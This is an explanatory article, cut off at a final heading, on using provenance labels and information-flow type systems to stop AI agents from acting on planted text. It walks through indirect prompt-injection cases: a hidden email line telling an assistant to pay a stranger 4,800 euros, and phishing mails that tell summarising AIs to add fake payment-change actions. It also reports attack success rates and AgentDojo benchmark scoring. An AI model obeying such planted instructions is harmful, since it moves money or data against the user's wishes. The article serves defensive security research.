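# Information-flow type systems with provenance labels for controlling what AI agents may do

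## Labels that record where an agent's data came from

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account. Agents read text from many places and act with the authority of the person they work for, so a stranger's text can influence an action that the stranger had no right to take. One defence is information-flow control, which attaches a provenance label to each piece of data to record which sources influenced it, and blocks an action when the labels show that the wrong source influenced it. An information-flow type system makes the same check on a program's code before it runs.

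The idea is much older than agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agent systems, cites Denning's 1976 lattice model of secure information flow as one of the field's foundations.

### The agent loop and a planted email

Most agents run in a loop, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, reduce to a few lines. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call one tool with particular arguments. In symbols,

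M : Msg* × F* → ToolCall | Answer

where Msg* is the sequence of messages so far and F* is the list of tools. A request is only text in an agreed format, and the model itself cannot touch the inbox or the bank. The application carries out the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until a final answer comes back. So there is always a moment between request and action when ordinary software can refuse. The trouble is that every tool result lands in the same conversation as the user's instructions, and the model reads all of it.

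Suppose Ana keeps the accounts of a small firm and has an AI assistant with three tools, one for reading her mail, one for sending mail and one for making payments. She types "summarise this morning's mail", and the assistant fetches two messages. One is from Ben, a colleague, about next month's budget. The other is about an invoice, from a stranger posing as a supplier, who has added a line, invisible on Ana's screen, instructing any AI assistant to first pay 4,800 euros to a new account. If the model follows that instruction, its next output is a payment request that the application cannot distinguish from one Ana wanted.

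This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the assistant will read it and never talks to the assistant directly. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) classes the worst cases as examples of the confused deputy, an older term from computer security for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes emails of this kind that are in circulation, using examples collected by the email security company Barracuda. One invoice email contained a hidden block with instructions for the summarising AI to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. The AI did not need a payment tool, because the summary would nudge an employee into wiring the money.

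### Why filters and training give no guarantee

Training the model to ignore such text or putting a filter in front of it helps, but neither is a complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by putting user input into a slot that the database engine never treats as a command. A language model has no such slot. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and it has learned to treat instructions and data differently only most of the time.

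Early prompt injections were crude commands, but the effective ones now look like ordinary office correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a chatty follow-up about restructuring materials that mentions in passing that the assistant has full authorisation to submit employee details to a "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing. Filters that sort inputs into malicious and normal usually miss such messages because, according to OpenAI, detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

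The best public numbers on training come from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually would, so these rates are higher than a real attacker would usually achieve with a single attempt. But even at the lowest rate, an attacker who sent Ana 200 emails would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the attempts were independent.

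Newer models do far better against the attacks from that competition, and several let through fewer than 1%. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a stronger automated attacker, and the most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted it in only 66 of 100 scenarios. Some open-weight models resisted it in only one. The team had switched off the defences outside the model, so the figures are for the model alone, and the planted instructions asked for irrelevant tool calls, many of them harmless. Still, weaker attackers had no success against Gemini 4 Argon in their first 150 tries, which suggests that a model's robustness depends partly on the attacker.

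It is less clear how much damage prompt injection does at present. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put it first on its August 2026 list for language-model applications, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not make the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because teams already spend heavily on preventing it. It advises teams to assume that the model's boundary will fail and to limit what the model's outputs can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs.

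David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Provenance labels can make this rule precise enough for software to apply.

### What a provenance label is

Fix a set of sources, say Ana's keyboard, Ben's mailbox and the open web, and give each source s a label λ(s). Labels have an order, written ⊑ and read "may flow to". The label on a value v is correct if

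λ(s) ⊑ label(v) for every source s that influenced v.

Under this definition, a label must include every source that affected the data, but it may also include sources that did not.

The smallest useful set has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Trusted data sits at the bottom because the order describes where data may go. A place that accepts untrusted data can safely take trusted data too, but a place that requires trusted data must reject untrusted data. When two values combine, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least label at or above both. T ⊔ T = T and every other combination gives U, so one untrusted sentence in a fifty-page file makes a summary of the file untrusted.

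A lattice is an order in which any two labels have a join and also a greatest label below both, though label tracking hardly ever needs the latter. Richer lattices keep more detail than just T or U. For example, a label can be the set of principals who may have written the data. A principal is any party that can own data or hold authority, such as a user, an agent, or a tool. One writer set may flow to another if the second contains the first. The join is the union, because anyone who could have shaped either input could have shaped the result. Such a set is an integrity label, which records who may have influenced a value.

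Confidentiality labels, which restrict who may learn a value, are ordered in the opposite direction. Each label is the set of permitted readers, and data may flow only to labels that add no readers. The join of two labels is therefore their intersection, so a text that draws on two documents may be shown only to people who could read both.

A full label pairs the two. These pairs form a product lattice, so joining two labels means joining each half separately. For a text built from Ana's two emails, the join looks like this (Ben copied in Carla, a colleague).

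| Text | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's email | {Ben} | {Ana, Ben, Carla} |
| The stranger's email | {stranger} | {Ana, stranger} |
| Summary of both | {Ben, stranger} | {Ana} |

Ana's request doesn't change the label in the last row because Costa and colleagues by default put the user's instructions at the bottom of the lattice, as trusted and public. We can return to the two-point lattice by choosing which writers to trust, say Ana and Ben, and labeling a value T exactly when all its possible writers are among them. The summary is then labeled U because its possible writers include someone other than Ana and Ben.

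Nobody can yet trace word by word how a model's output depends on its context, so Costa and colleagues label the output with the join of the labels on everything in that context. A payment request made after the model has read both emails therefore has the stranger among its possible writers. A payment tool is a sink, an operation with consequences that requires certain labels on its inputs. If it requires T, the application refuses the call. This works without anyone recognising the stranger's email as an attack, but the application would also refuse the call if the email were a genuine invoice, which is the method's obvious drawback.

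The reader half of a label is useful even without an attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an assistant is clearing Alex's inbox, which contains unreleased sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco. Once the assistant has read both, its reply has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant may not send it to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant could have sent the reply without asking Alex.

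The product of two trust levels and two secrecy levels has four labels. Trusted-public is the lowest and untrusted-secret is the highest. Trusted-secret and untrusted-public lie between them, and neither ranks above the other. Data from a company database is typically trusted-secret and web search results are typically untrusted-public, so a report that draws on both is untrusted-secret. It should not influence a payment or leave the company.

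### What the label leaves out

The label T means that data came from a trusted source, not that it is true or harmless. If Ben mistypes an amount, the wrong amount is still labeled T because it came from Ben. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an outcome from the evidence that supports it, and point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Most U data is harmless, including the canteen's lunch menu and almost every newsletter. The other half of the label pair records secrecy, so a stranger's confidential job application is labeled both untrusted and secret.

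Authentication is the neighbour that people most often mistake for provenance, and two emails show the difference.

In the first, Ben forwards a supplier's message to Ana with "can you deal with this?" at the top. A system that labels mail by sender would wrongly label it all {Ben}, though the supplier wrote most of the words. The correct label for the whole message is {Ben, supplier}. A finer scheme could label Ben's line and the quoted text separately, and Costa and colleagues allow a separate label on each field of a tool's result. But in the body of an email, the boundary between comment and quotation is often marked only by layout, which the supplier can imitate. Unless the mail system records that boundary reliably, the join, {Ben, supplier}, is the safe choice.

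Ben read the supplier's message before writing that line, so strictly speaking the supplier influenced Ben's words too. In practice, tracking starts when a tool reads the data, and a person counts as a source. If Ben writes "I've checked this, please pay", he has vouched for the invoice, and the label cannot show whether the supplier fooled him.

The second email has a sender address that passes every check and a body of unknown authorship. The campaign that Mascellino describes came close to this. The sample came from a public-sector domain, had a trusted spam score, and showed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, so it looked like internal correspondence. Checks on a sending domain can establish which mail system sent a message, but not who wrote the text. The writer might be an intruder in the account, or a visitor to a web form that mails out whatever people type. It therefore makes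 sense to label the address T, if the mail server verified it, and the body U. Ana's assistant could then safely sort mail by sender but could not use the body to choose a bank account. Web browsers can identify sources more easily, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, because a script on a web page usually comes from an explicit address over an encrypted connection. An instruction in the middle of an agent's context has no comparable evidence of its source.

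### Types, capabilities and roles

A type system is a set of rules that gives every expression in a program a type, such as number or text, and rejects programs in which the types do not fit, usually before they run. An information-flow type system adds a label to the type, such as T for trusted or U for untrusted. If the payment function takes an account number of type "text, T", a program that passes it "text, U" fails to compile. Such rules are designed to ensure noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the trusted outputs.

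Labels describe data and leave open who may act on it. For that, security engineers use capabilities and roles. A capability is an unforgeable value whose possession permits an operation. If Ana's assistant can pay only by presenting a payment handle, an agent that never received the handle cannot pay, whatever anyone persuades it to attempt. (CaMeL, an agent system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses "capability" for something else, the metadata attached to each value. "Value metadata" is the less confusing name.)

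A role is a named bundle of authority that an organisation assigns to principals. Ana might have the approver role, which lets her release payments, while the part of the assistant that reads mail has a reader role that doesn't let it send anything. A role can also act as a principal, so a label can name "approver" instead of Ana. Descriptions of the agent loop also use "role" in a sense unrelated to authority, to mean whoever produced a message in the conversation (system, user, assistant or tool).

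### The planner and the quarantined model

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The planner takes the user's request and decides on tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

When Ana asks for a summary of her latest email, the planner requests the fetch, and the controller stores the email in a variable, `$VAR1`, without showing the planner its contents. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary in `$VAR2` and reports to the planner only that the job is finished. The planner then requests that the controller display `$VAR2`. The planner can make payments, but it receives only the variable names, so the stranger's hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot pay anyone. Willison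 allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's output to the planner only when that output is a choice from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked it.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and a single mistake that lets raw text reach the planner defeats its purpose. The user is also still exposed, because the summary on Ana's screen can still contain the fake priority action from Barracuda's example, and she may act on it. Costa and colleagues' basic policy would also let this summary through, because it treats answers to the user as inconsequential and checks only tool calls. They do say where to add a check if that assumption doesn't hold.

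In April 2025 Willison added a note that the CaMeL paper had found a potential flaw in the pattern. The pattern has at least one gap, which appears when Ana asks the agent to "pay the invoice in the latest email". The planner can request a payment to the account number in `$VAR3` without reading the stranger's text, and the money still goes to the stranger. Hiding the text protected the choice of tool but not the tool's arguments. A label recording where `$VAR3` came from would have caught the problem.

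### How AgentDojo keeps score

Researchers test most agent defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark introduced by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four working environments whose state changes, such as an inbox that fills up and a bank balance that goes down. Each environment has a set of user tasks and a set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

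| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a typical banking pair, the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a text file, while an attacker plants text instructing it to send the attacker as much money as possible. The benchmark has since grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports over 900 combinations, so scores from different years may not cover the same cases.

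AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and injection task in which the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the attacker achieves the goal of the injection task. Fixed code computes all three by checking outcomes such as whether money was transferred. AgentDojo avoids using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

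In 2024 the best models completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of pairs, or 8% with an added detector. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed attacks of this sort had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, though their own adaptive attacker still broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries, against a Gemini model with all its defences switched on. Recent models without a given defence therefore do almost as well as a defence that reports no successful attacks on AgentDojo, unless the attacks were adaptive. The utility figures are more informative, because they show how many of the 97 tasks an agent can still finish when its labels are checked.

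## How typing rules track trusted and untrusted data

When Ana's assistant asked to pay the stranger, the application blocked the payment at the moment of the request. If the assistant's steps are written as a program, a compiler can reject the program before any step runs. The compiler works out which inputs could influence which operations without reading the stranger's email. It uses only the program's text and a declared label for each input, such as U for the body of an email.

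Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave several reasons for checking information flows before a program runs. An approved program runs faster because it needs few label checks at run time. Checking early also avoids leaks through run-time refusals. For example, a program that holds a secret number x could attempt x forbidden operations, and anyone who reads the log of refusals would learn x. Denning also noted that a compiler can verify only the flows that the program's text specifies, so a write past the end of an array or a hardware fault can move data in ways the compiler never examined.

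Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, worked out the method in enough detail to build into an ordinary compiler. For the statement `c := a*2 + b`, the compiler gives the right-hand side the join of the labels of a and b, then checks that this join may flow to the label of c. They wrote about secrecy, but the method relies only on the lattice, so it works equally well with T ⊑ U. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, thought nobody had yet satisfactorily shown the analysis to be correct. They rewrote it as a type system for both secrecy and integrity, and proved what it guarantees about the programs it accepts.

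### The rules of a small language

The example here is a small language with variables, assignments, conditionals, loops, a command `skip` that does nothing, and one sink, `pay(account, amount)`. A typing environment Γ gives each variable a fixed label, and Γ ⊢ e : ℓ means that expression e has label ℓ given those variable labels.

Commands produce no value, so they get no label of their own. The compiler checks each command under a program-counter label, pc, which is the label of the data that decided whether the command runs. At the top of the program pc = T, because only Ana's request started the program. Denning credits the idea of such a label to Fenton, whose abstract machine raised it on entering a conditional and restored the old label on leaving.

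| Construct | When it type-checks |
|---|---|
| Constant n | Always, and n : T |
| Variable x | Always, and x : Γ(x) |
| Operator, e₁ op e₂ | If e₁ : ℓ₁ and e₂ : ℓ₂, the result has label ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ |
| Subsumption | If e : T, then also e : U |
| `x := e` | e : ℓ and ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(x) |
| `c₁; c₂` | c₁ and c₂ both type-check under pc |
| `if e then c₁ else c₂` | e : ℓ, and c₁ and c₂ both type-check under pc ⊔ ℓ |
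| `while e do c` | e : ℓ, and c type-checks under pc ⊔ ℓ |
| `pay(e₁, e₂)` | e₁ : T, e₂ : T and pc = T |

Constants are trusted because they come from the program's author. The subsumption rule expresses the order T ⊑ U, so a trusted value (T) can be treated as untrusted (U), but no rule allows the reverse.

Volpano and colleagues use command types instead of a pc. They give a command the type "τ cmd" when every variable it assigns to has label τ or higher, and a conditional type-checks only if its branches have a command type that matches the label of the condition. A command of type U cmd writes only to untrusted variables, so it is safe under an untrusted condition. It is also safe under a trusted condition, which is why subtyping for commands runs in the opposite direction from subtyping for data. The two styles are equivalent, but the pc version is easier to follow by hand.

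Their language has no sinks either, because a program produces output by assigning to a variable that someone reads afterwards. The payment rule still follows from the assignment rule. Suppose the bank reads a variable `payments` with label T, and `pay` appends an entry to it. The assignment rule then requires the join of pc and both arguments' labels to flow to T, so all three must be T. Denning and Denning had much the same rule for procedure calls in 1977, requiring the labels of all the conditions surrounding a call to flow to everything the procedure may write to.

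### Redirecting a payment and triggering one

Two short programs show why the payment rule mentions pc as well as the arguments. In both, `body` is the text of the stranger's email, so Γ(body) = U. The first program, Redirect, takes the account number from the email:

```
account := find_account(body);
pay(account, 4800)
```

Give `account` the label U and check the program line by line.

1. body : U, by the variable rule.
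2. find_account(body) : U, treating the function as an operator with one argument.
3. The assignment type-checks, because U ⊔ T = U and U ⊑ Γ(account).
4. 4800 : T, by the constant rule.
5. The payment needs account : T. But account : U, and no rule lowers a label, so the compiler rejects the program.

If `account` were declared as T, the payment would type-check, but the assignment above it would fail because U may not flow to T.

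In the second program, Trigger, every argument is a constant. `SUPPLIER` stands for the account number of a real supplier Ana has paid before.

```
if contains(body, "final reminder")
  then pay(SUPPLIER, 4800)
  else skip
```

1. contains(body, "final reminder") : U, because U ⊔ T = U.
2. The compiler therefore checks both branches under pc = T ⊔ U = U.
3. SUPPLIER : T and 4800 : T, by the constant rule.
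4. The payment needs pc = T, but here pc = U, so the compiler rejects the program.

Without the condition on pc, Trigger would type-check because no text from the email reaches the bank, even though the email determines whether 4,800 euros leave the account.

Redirect contains an explicit flow, in which an operation passes on data derived from its operands. Trigger contains an implicit flow, in which data decides whether an operation happens. It may look like the milder problem, since the stranger can only make Ana pay a genuine supplier at the wrong time. But implicit flows can carry whole values. Consider this line, where `d1` is meant to be trusted:

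```
if digit(account, 1) = 7 then d1 := 7 else skip
```

With ten such lines for each digit, a program can copy the stranger's account number into variables that are only assigned constants. A checker that ignored pc would label the copy T and allow the payment.

An implicit flow exists even when the branch containing the assignment does not run. Suppose a program sets `hold := 1` and then runs `if contains(body, "approved") then hold := 0 else skip`. If the email lacks the word, the conditional assigns nothing, but the final value of `hold` still depends on the email. The compiler checks both branches, so it rejects the program if `hold` is T. This flow is harder for a monitor to detect if it follows only a single run, because the assignment is in the branch that the run skipped.

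### What a well-typed program guarantees

The rules would be worth little if they only enforced themselves, so the guarantee has to refer to what programs do. Let a memory μ be the values of all variables at one moment. Two memories agree on trusted data, written μ ≈ ν, if μ(x) = ν(x) for every variable x with Γ(x) = T. A command c satisfies noninterference for integrity if the following holds for all μ and ν:

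if μ ≈ ν, and c started in μ ends in μ′, and c started in ν ends in ν′, then μ′ ≈ ν′.

Volpano and colleagues proved this for every well-typed command and any lattice, with "labels at or below τ" in place of T. In Ana's case, let μ contain the fake invoice, and let ν be identical except that it contains the canteen menu instead. If a well-typed program finishes on both, it leaves the same list of payments in each.

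The proof uses two lemmas. By Simple Security, an expression with label T reads only T variables. By Confinement, a command that type-checks under pc = U never assigns to a T variable. The next step is to run the program on μ and ν side by side.

- At an assignment to a T variable, the expression has label T. By Simple Security it reads only variables on which the two memories agree, so both runs store the same value. An assignment to a U variable cannot break the agreement.
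- At a conditional whose condition is T, both runs take the same branch, and the argument repeats inside it.
- At a conditional whose condition is U, the runs may take different branches. By Confinement neither branch changes a trusted variable, so the memories still agree afterwards.

Loops work like conditionals, and sequences apply the argument twice.

It matters that this proof uses the ordinary meaning of programs, in which values have no labels. Earlier proofs attached labels to values at run time and showed that the compiler's labels matched them. Volpano and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the run-time labels were right in the first place. Their own approach justifies a rule that looks wrong:

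```
if contains(body, "urgent")
  then let y := 1 in c1
  else let y := 0 in c2
```

The local variable `y` may have label T, even though its value shows which branch the email selected. T is an incorrect label for `y` under the definition given earlier, but the error is harmless because `c1` and `c2` must type-check under pc = U, so they cannot copy `y` into a trusted variable or make a payment.

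The theorem assumes a deterministic language, but language models usually give random outputs. If a program stores a random number in a trusted variable, two runs from the same memory can leave different values there, and the theorem fails. The quarantined model doesn't cause this problem, because its output is labeled U and one can treat its random choices as another untrusted input. But the planner's output is trusted and random, so the guarantee has to be about probabilities. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a probabilistic version of noninterference for LLMBDA, a small language for writing agents, and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step. LLMBDA tracks labels while the program runs, but their theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that generate code and then run it.

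### Programs that hang or fail

The definition of noninterference compares only runs that finish, and this leaves a gap:

```
while contains(body, "final reminder") do skip;
pay(SUPPLIER, 4800)
```

The loop type-checks because `skip` is allowed under any pc. After the loop, pc is T again, so the payment type-checks too. If the email contains the phrase, the program loops forever and never pays; otherwise it sends the payment. Whether Ana pays therefore depends on the email, which was the reason for rejecting Trigger, yet the program satisfies the definition. This form of the property is called termination-insensitive noninterference.

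A stricter rule could forbid every loop with an untrusted condition, but many ordinary programs loop over data received from outside. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008) describe the gap as a trade-off for a fairly permissive security condition.

If a program produces no output until the end, whether it finishes reveals at most one bit, and people often cited that limit to defend allowing this leak. A program that produces output as it runs can reveal more. For example, one that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hangs when the count reaches a secret number, reveals the whole number. Askarov and colleagues proved that an attacker can do no better than this kind of brute-force guessing. No attacker can reliably learn the secret in time polynomial in its length, and if the secret is uniformly random, seeing a polynomial amount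 of output gives only a negligible advantage in guessing it. The leak is therefore serious for a four-digit PIN but unimportant for a long random key.

The same trick lets a stranger choose where a series of Ana's payments stops, but not change the payee or amount of any payment.

A program can leak secret data by crashing, just as it can by hanging. In an example from Denning and Denning, a program repeatedly adds a secret number x to a running sum and writes the number of additions so far to a public file. The program crashes when the sum exceeds the largest number the machine can hold. Dividing that number by the last count in the file gives an estimate of x. Denning and Denning proposed switching off such error traps except where the program states how to handle the error, because the compiler can then check the handling code like any other code.

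Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL, where the code that tracks labels runs inside an ordinary Python retry loop that does not track them. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit about it. A single bit would hardly matter, but the loop allows repeated attempts, and an adaptive program can use them to extract the whole secret.

Bay and Askarov write in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* that the weaker property is reasonable for code trusted not to exploit such channels aggressively, while untrusted code needs a stronger one. For an agent, this suggests asking what the planner had read when it wrote the program. If it had read only Ana's request, its program is much closer to trusted code than if it had also read the stranger's email.

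### Safe programs that fail to type

The opposite error is rejecting a safe program, which is sometimes unavoidable. Denning and Denning consider a statement that sets y to 0 if the computation f(x) halts. A compiler that could always tell whether x influences y could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So the compiler has to check every flow that the program's text specifies, even those that can never happen. It will reject a forbidden assignment inside `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then ...`, although that assignment never runs.

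Reusing a variable is a more ordinary way to get a safe program rejected. Here `show` displays a value to Ana and accepts any label:

```
amount := find_amount(body);
show(amount);
amount := 4800;
pay(SUPPLIER, amount)
```

By the last line, `amount` contains a constant, and the email does not influence the payment. But the variable has one label for the whole program. If that label is T, the first line fails, and if it is U, the last line fails.

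Hunt and Sands (2006), in *On Flow-Sensitive Security Types*, let the label change as the program proceeds. Their judgement has the form

pc ⊢ Γ {c} Γ′

where Γ gives the labels before the command c and Γ′ gives them after it. If e : ℓ, the assignment `x := e` replaces x's old label with ℓ ⊔ pc. In the example, `amount` is U after the first line, stays U while the program shows it, and becomes T after the third line. The payment then type-checks.

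At a conditional, the compiler checks both branches starting from the same Γ and joins the results, so a variable that is T at the end of one branch and U at the end of the other is U afterwards. For a loop, it checks the body repeatedly until the labels stop changing. This process must end, because labels only move up from one pass to the next and the lattice is finite. Hunt and Sands proved noninterference for this system as well, again leaving aside runs that don't finish, so a variable that ends up trusted depends only on variables that were trusted at the start.

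Their system still rejects some safe programs. Suppose `n` is a number from the email:

```
if n = 0 then fee := n else fee := 0
```

The fee is 0 in either case, but both assignments happen under pc = U, so `fee` is labeled U and Ana's assistant cannot pay it. The rules compare only labels, so they don't take into account that both assignments set the same value.

The extra flexibility does not require the recipient to have a more complicated checker. If the programmer renames the second `amount` to `amount2`, the fixed-label rules accept the program. Hunt and Sands showed that any program their system accepts has an equivalent version, with extra variables, that type-checks under fixed labels. They suggest that a code producer could use the permissive system and send the rewritten version to a recipient with a simple checker. This seems to suit agents, because the guarantee depends on a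 correct checker and a small checker is easier to get right.

Shared functions cause a similar problem. If a function that tidies up account numbers must accept numbers from emails, its parameter has to be U. With fixed labels, its result is then also U, so even Ana's trusted account number comes back unusable. Denning and Denning solved this by labeling each call separately with the join of its arguments' labels. This is sound if the function computes its result only from its arguments and constants, and writes to nothing outside itself. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, later let programmers write procedures generic in their arguments' labels, just as a sorting routine can be generic in the type of the items it sorts.

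### A word that turns U into T

No refinement of this kind will accept a program in which an email actually determines a payment. But part of Ana's job is paying invoices that arrive by email, so a usable language needs a way to treat untrusted data as trusted after a suitable check. *Trust in the λ-calculus* (Ørbæk and Palsberg, 1997) added a construct for this to the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language whose programs consist of functions and their applications.

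They had web servers in mind. A server of that period could start a program named in a visitor's request, and it was vital to check the name on every path from the request to the command that started the program. Their analysis does not perform the check. It makes sure that no path skips it, by means of three constructs:

- `trust E` has label T, whatever the label of E.
- `distrust E` has label U, whatever the label of E.
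- `check E` type-checks only if E has label T.

A programmer writes `trust` after data passes a test and `check` where using untrusted data would be dangerous. In one example, a network server reads a request and a signature. If the signature is valid, the server passes `trust request` to the event handler. Otherwise, it passes the request to an error handler without marking it as trusted. The event handler starts with `check request`, so forgetting the test elsewhere in the program causes a type error.

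Functions have labels as well, because a function may itself come from an untrusted source. Write τ → t^u for a function type with arguments of type τ and results of type t and label u. If the function itself has label w, then applying it gives

(τ → t^u)^w applied to an argument of type τ has type t^(u ⊔ w).

An untrusted function thus gives untrusted results even when its return type is trusted. The same rule covers implicit flows without a pc label. The λ-calculus can represent true and false as functions that choose between two alternatives, so a conditional applies its condition to the two branches, and an untrusted condition makes the result untrusted.

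This works because the language has no side effects, and it makes the position of `check` matter. Suppose Trigger returns a payment order instead of paying directly. A `check` around the whole conditional catches the email's influence, since the chosen order has label U, but a `check` around `SUPPLIER` inside the branch misses it, because the account number is a trusted constant. In a language where programs can pay from inside a branch, the pc has to track the email's influence.

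Ørbæk and Palsberg proved that a well-typed program keeps its type as it runs. Since `check (distrust E)` has no type, such a program never reaches a failing check. They also proved that deleting all three constructs after type-checking doesn't change the program's results, so the protection adds no run-time overhead. The compiler can infer the labels in time proportional to the cube of the program's length, so the programmer only has to write the few constructs. Ribeiro, Figueiredo and Camarão (2013), in *Mechanized metatheory for a λ-calculus with trust types*, later formalised the system in Coq, another proof checker, and derived a certified type checker from it.

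These theorems cannot include noninterference, because `trust` exists to let untrusted data influence trusted results. Volpano and colleagues call this construct useful in practice, but adding it to their language would rule out their soundness theorem, and they found it hard to say what the analysis would still guarantee.

Changing the last line of Redirect to `pay(trust account, 4800)` makes the program type-check, even though nobody has tested `account`. Ørbæk and Palsberg leave such tests to the careful program designer, so the guarantee depends on the designer's judgement in each use of `trust`.

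They knew that this matters more when many people write one system. They suggest wrapping every function from an untrusted module in `distrust`, and compare modules that use `trust` to the "unsafe" modules of the language Modula-3, which may bypass the normal type rules and need extra care. They add that some outside mechanism might ensure that only trustworthy programmers write the trusted modules.

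If a model writes the program and may use `trust` anywhere, it can approve the stranger's account number by mistake, and the type checker will accept it. The language therefore has to restrict `trust`, for example by reserving it for a few reviewed library functions or by tying its use to the authority of a particular principal. Myers and Liskov did the latter for secrecy labels, where code may relax an owner's restrictions only if it runs with that owner's authority.

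## Checking labels while the program runs

A type checker needs a complete program, and an agent in the ordinary loop doesn't have one until the task is over. Ana's assistant, for example, chooses its second tool call after reading the result of the first. Agents that write code do have a program to check, but the model writes it during the task. Garby and colleagues compare this with JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code, so an analysis done beforehand can't cover that part of the program. The labels may also be unknown in advance, because "the latest email" could come from Ben or from a stranger, depending on who wrote last.

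One approach is to have the model write a whole program and type-check it before anything runs. *SPA* (2026) does this with a verifier that goes through a generated plan in order, joins pc with the labels of the variables each step uses, and admits a tool call only if the result satisfies the tool's policy. The approach in this section instead uses a monitor, which is software that attaches labels to the actual values and checks them during execution. A monitor applies much the same rules as a type checker, but it follows a single run. It can therefore accept a program with a forbidden payment in a branch that never runs, since that payment does no harm, but it can also miss flows that a type checker would find.

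### One label for everything in hand

The simplest monitor keeps one label for the whole computation. LIO, a library for the programming language Haskell that *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (2011) introduced, works this way. Its current label, written cur here, "floats" above the label of everything the program has looked at. Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2019), in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*, give the rules for a small version of such a language:

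- `unlabel(v)` opens a labeled value. If v has label ℓ, cur becomes cur ⊔ ℓ.
- A write to a location with label ℓ goes ahead only if cur ⊑ ℓ. Treated as such a write, a payment needs cur = T.
- `toLabeled(c)` runs the computation c, wraps its result in whatever label cur has reached by the end, and then restores the old value of cur.
- `labelOf(v)` returns the label of v without opening it. This also raises cur to at least that label, since the label may itself depend on untrusted data.

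Suppose Ana wants a summary of the stranger's email and, separately, a payment to a regular supplier:

```
s := toLabeled(summarise(unlabel(email)));
pay(SUPPLIER, 4800)
```

The program starts with cur = T. Inside the `toLabeled` block, `unlabel` raises cur to U. When the summary is ready, LIO wraps it as a value with label U and sets cur back to T, so the payment goes through. Restoring the label is safe because the program cannot read the contents of `s` without another `unlabel`, which would raise cur again. Without `toLabeled`, cur would still be U at the second line, and LIO would reject the payment even though it does not depend on the email. This problem is called label creep, the tendency of labels to become more restrictive until the program can do nothing useful.

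LIO also has a clearance, which is an upper limit on cur. A program with clearance T can't open the stranger's email at all. In *Flexible dynamic information flow control in the presence of exceptions*, Stefan, Mazières and colleagues present a later version of LIO in which the program can catch the monitor's refusal as an exception, so one blocked payment need not end the whole task.

Costa and colleagues' basic planner resembles LIO without `toLabeled`, so once the stranger's email arrives, the label stays at U for the rest of the conversation.

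### Labeling computations or labeling values

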